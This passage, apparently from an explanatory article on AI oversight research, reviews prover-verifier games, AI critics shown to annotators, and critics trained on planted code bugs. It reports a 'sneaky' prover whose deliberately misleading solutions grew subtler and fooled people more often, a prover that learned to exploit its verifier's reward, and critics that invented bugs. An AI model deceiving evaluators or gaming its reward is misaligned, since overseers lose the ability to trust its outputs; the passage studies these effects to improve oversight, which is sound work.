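The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler as the rounds went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, a misleading solution gave Shawna's age correctly as 9 but then calculated 9 × 5 as 36. By the third round, a misleading solution calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader would have to compare the solution with the question to notice the wrong multiplier for Shawna's age.

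The ten people in a small pilot correctly labelled a fairly high share of the misleading solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. They had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Tiredness could explain the fall, but practice could not, because it should have made people better at spotting mistakes.

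If the result holds, the game trains a model to write solutions that are easier to judge when it is trying to help, and to mislead people more effectively when told to. The deception was intended, since the instructions for the sneaky role asked for a subtle flaw. OpenAI suggests that these deceptive solutions show where models need further improvement.

### When the reward was approval alone

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover was assigned no role and its reward was the verifier's score. Although the verifier had been trained on correct labels, the prover learned to exploit it. The team trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, added solutions from throughout that training to the verifier's data, and began another round. Over the rounds, the prover generally took longer to fall below 20%, and some verifiers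 eventually withstood the longest training the team tried.

Repeated correction therefore made the reward harder to exploit. The correction did not detectably improve people's judgments of the solutions, although this result also comes from the flawed pilot. It also required an answer key.

The game failed under some conditions. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiments, and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but people found its solutions hard to read. A different reward, which put correctness ahead of the verifier's score, also worked poorly. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could distinguish them by style without learning to recognise mistakes.

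The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this with a "translator" that rewrites a fixed solver's work in a form that a verifier can check. Solutions became easier to check, and the system did not become less accurate. The improvement in readability was qualitative, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work. It also suggests another possible reason for the original loss, which is that the provers could not reason privately before writing their solutions.

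### AI critics

A model can also help evaluators by directing them to possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise answers and showed its criticisms to annotators, who then found more flaws in every group of answers. They took about as many flaws from the model's criticisms as unassisted annotators found by themselves, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used.

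Annotators reported more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor flaws. Criticisms of what an answer failed to cover increased more than any other type, while criticisms of accuracy rose more modestly. Annotators also rated the answers lower. They spent only slightly longer on each answer, mainly to write down the additional criticisms.

Finding more flaws is useful only if the flaws are real. An annotator who accepts an invented criticism will reject a good answer, which lowers approval without improving the annotator's judgment. The critic had also learned from the same pool of annotators, so it could make them more careful but might have missed the same kinds of flaws they did.

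For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked criticisms of the altered code. Because they had planted a bug themselves, they knew of at least one mistake that a good critic should find. They recorded separately whether each criticism was comprehensive, invented a bug or dwelt on trivial faults, since a critic can find a serious bug and make a false claim in the same response.

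"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" (2024) describes models trained with RLHF, using evaluators' judgments, to critique code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred these critics' reviews to those of human contractors 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than the contractors did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a person into making a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

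In this case, RLHF itself improved the detection of errors. Because the contractors knew about the planted bug, a critic could not easily earn reward by sounding thorough while missing it. This safeguard works only for mistakes people know how to plant, and a critic could still earn reward for a plausible complaint about something else in the code. Kirchner and colleagues propose training critics on flawed solutions written by their sneaky prover, which could include mistakes people would not think of.

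### Which condition each case changed

These cases differ in three ways from training on the approval of an unaided evaluator who cannot check the answer: what the evaluator knew, whether an adversary looked for mistakes, and how closely the reward matched the truth.

| Case | Main condition changed | Did people's judgments set the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Possibly the link between reward and truth, through instructions to reward humility | Yes |
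| Debate | An adversary, supported by checked quotations | No, a model selected the arguments |
| Prover–verifier game | The link between reward and truth, with an adversary to improve the verifier | No, an answer key and a small model did |
| Critics shown to annotators | The evaluator's information | Not for the answers under review |
| Critics trained on planted bugs | The link between reward and truth | Yes |

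Three earlier cases fit the same scheme. Two gave the evaluator more information, one by adding white lines around the robot hand and the other by showing the reward model full stories in the re-run of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The third used feedback after a simulated purchase, which tied the reward more closely to whether the customer had received good advice.
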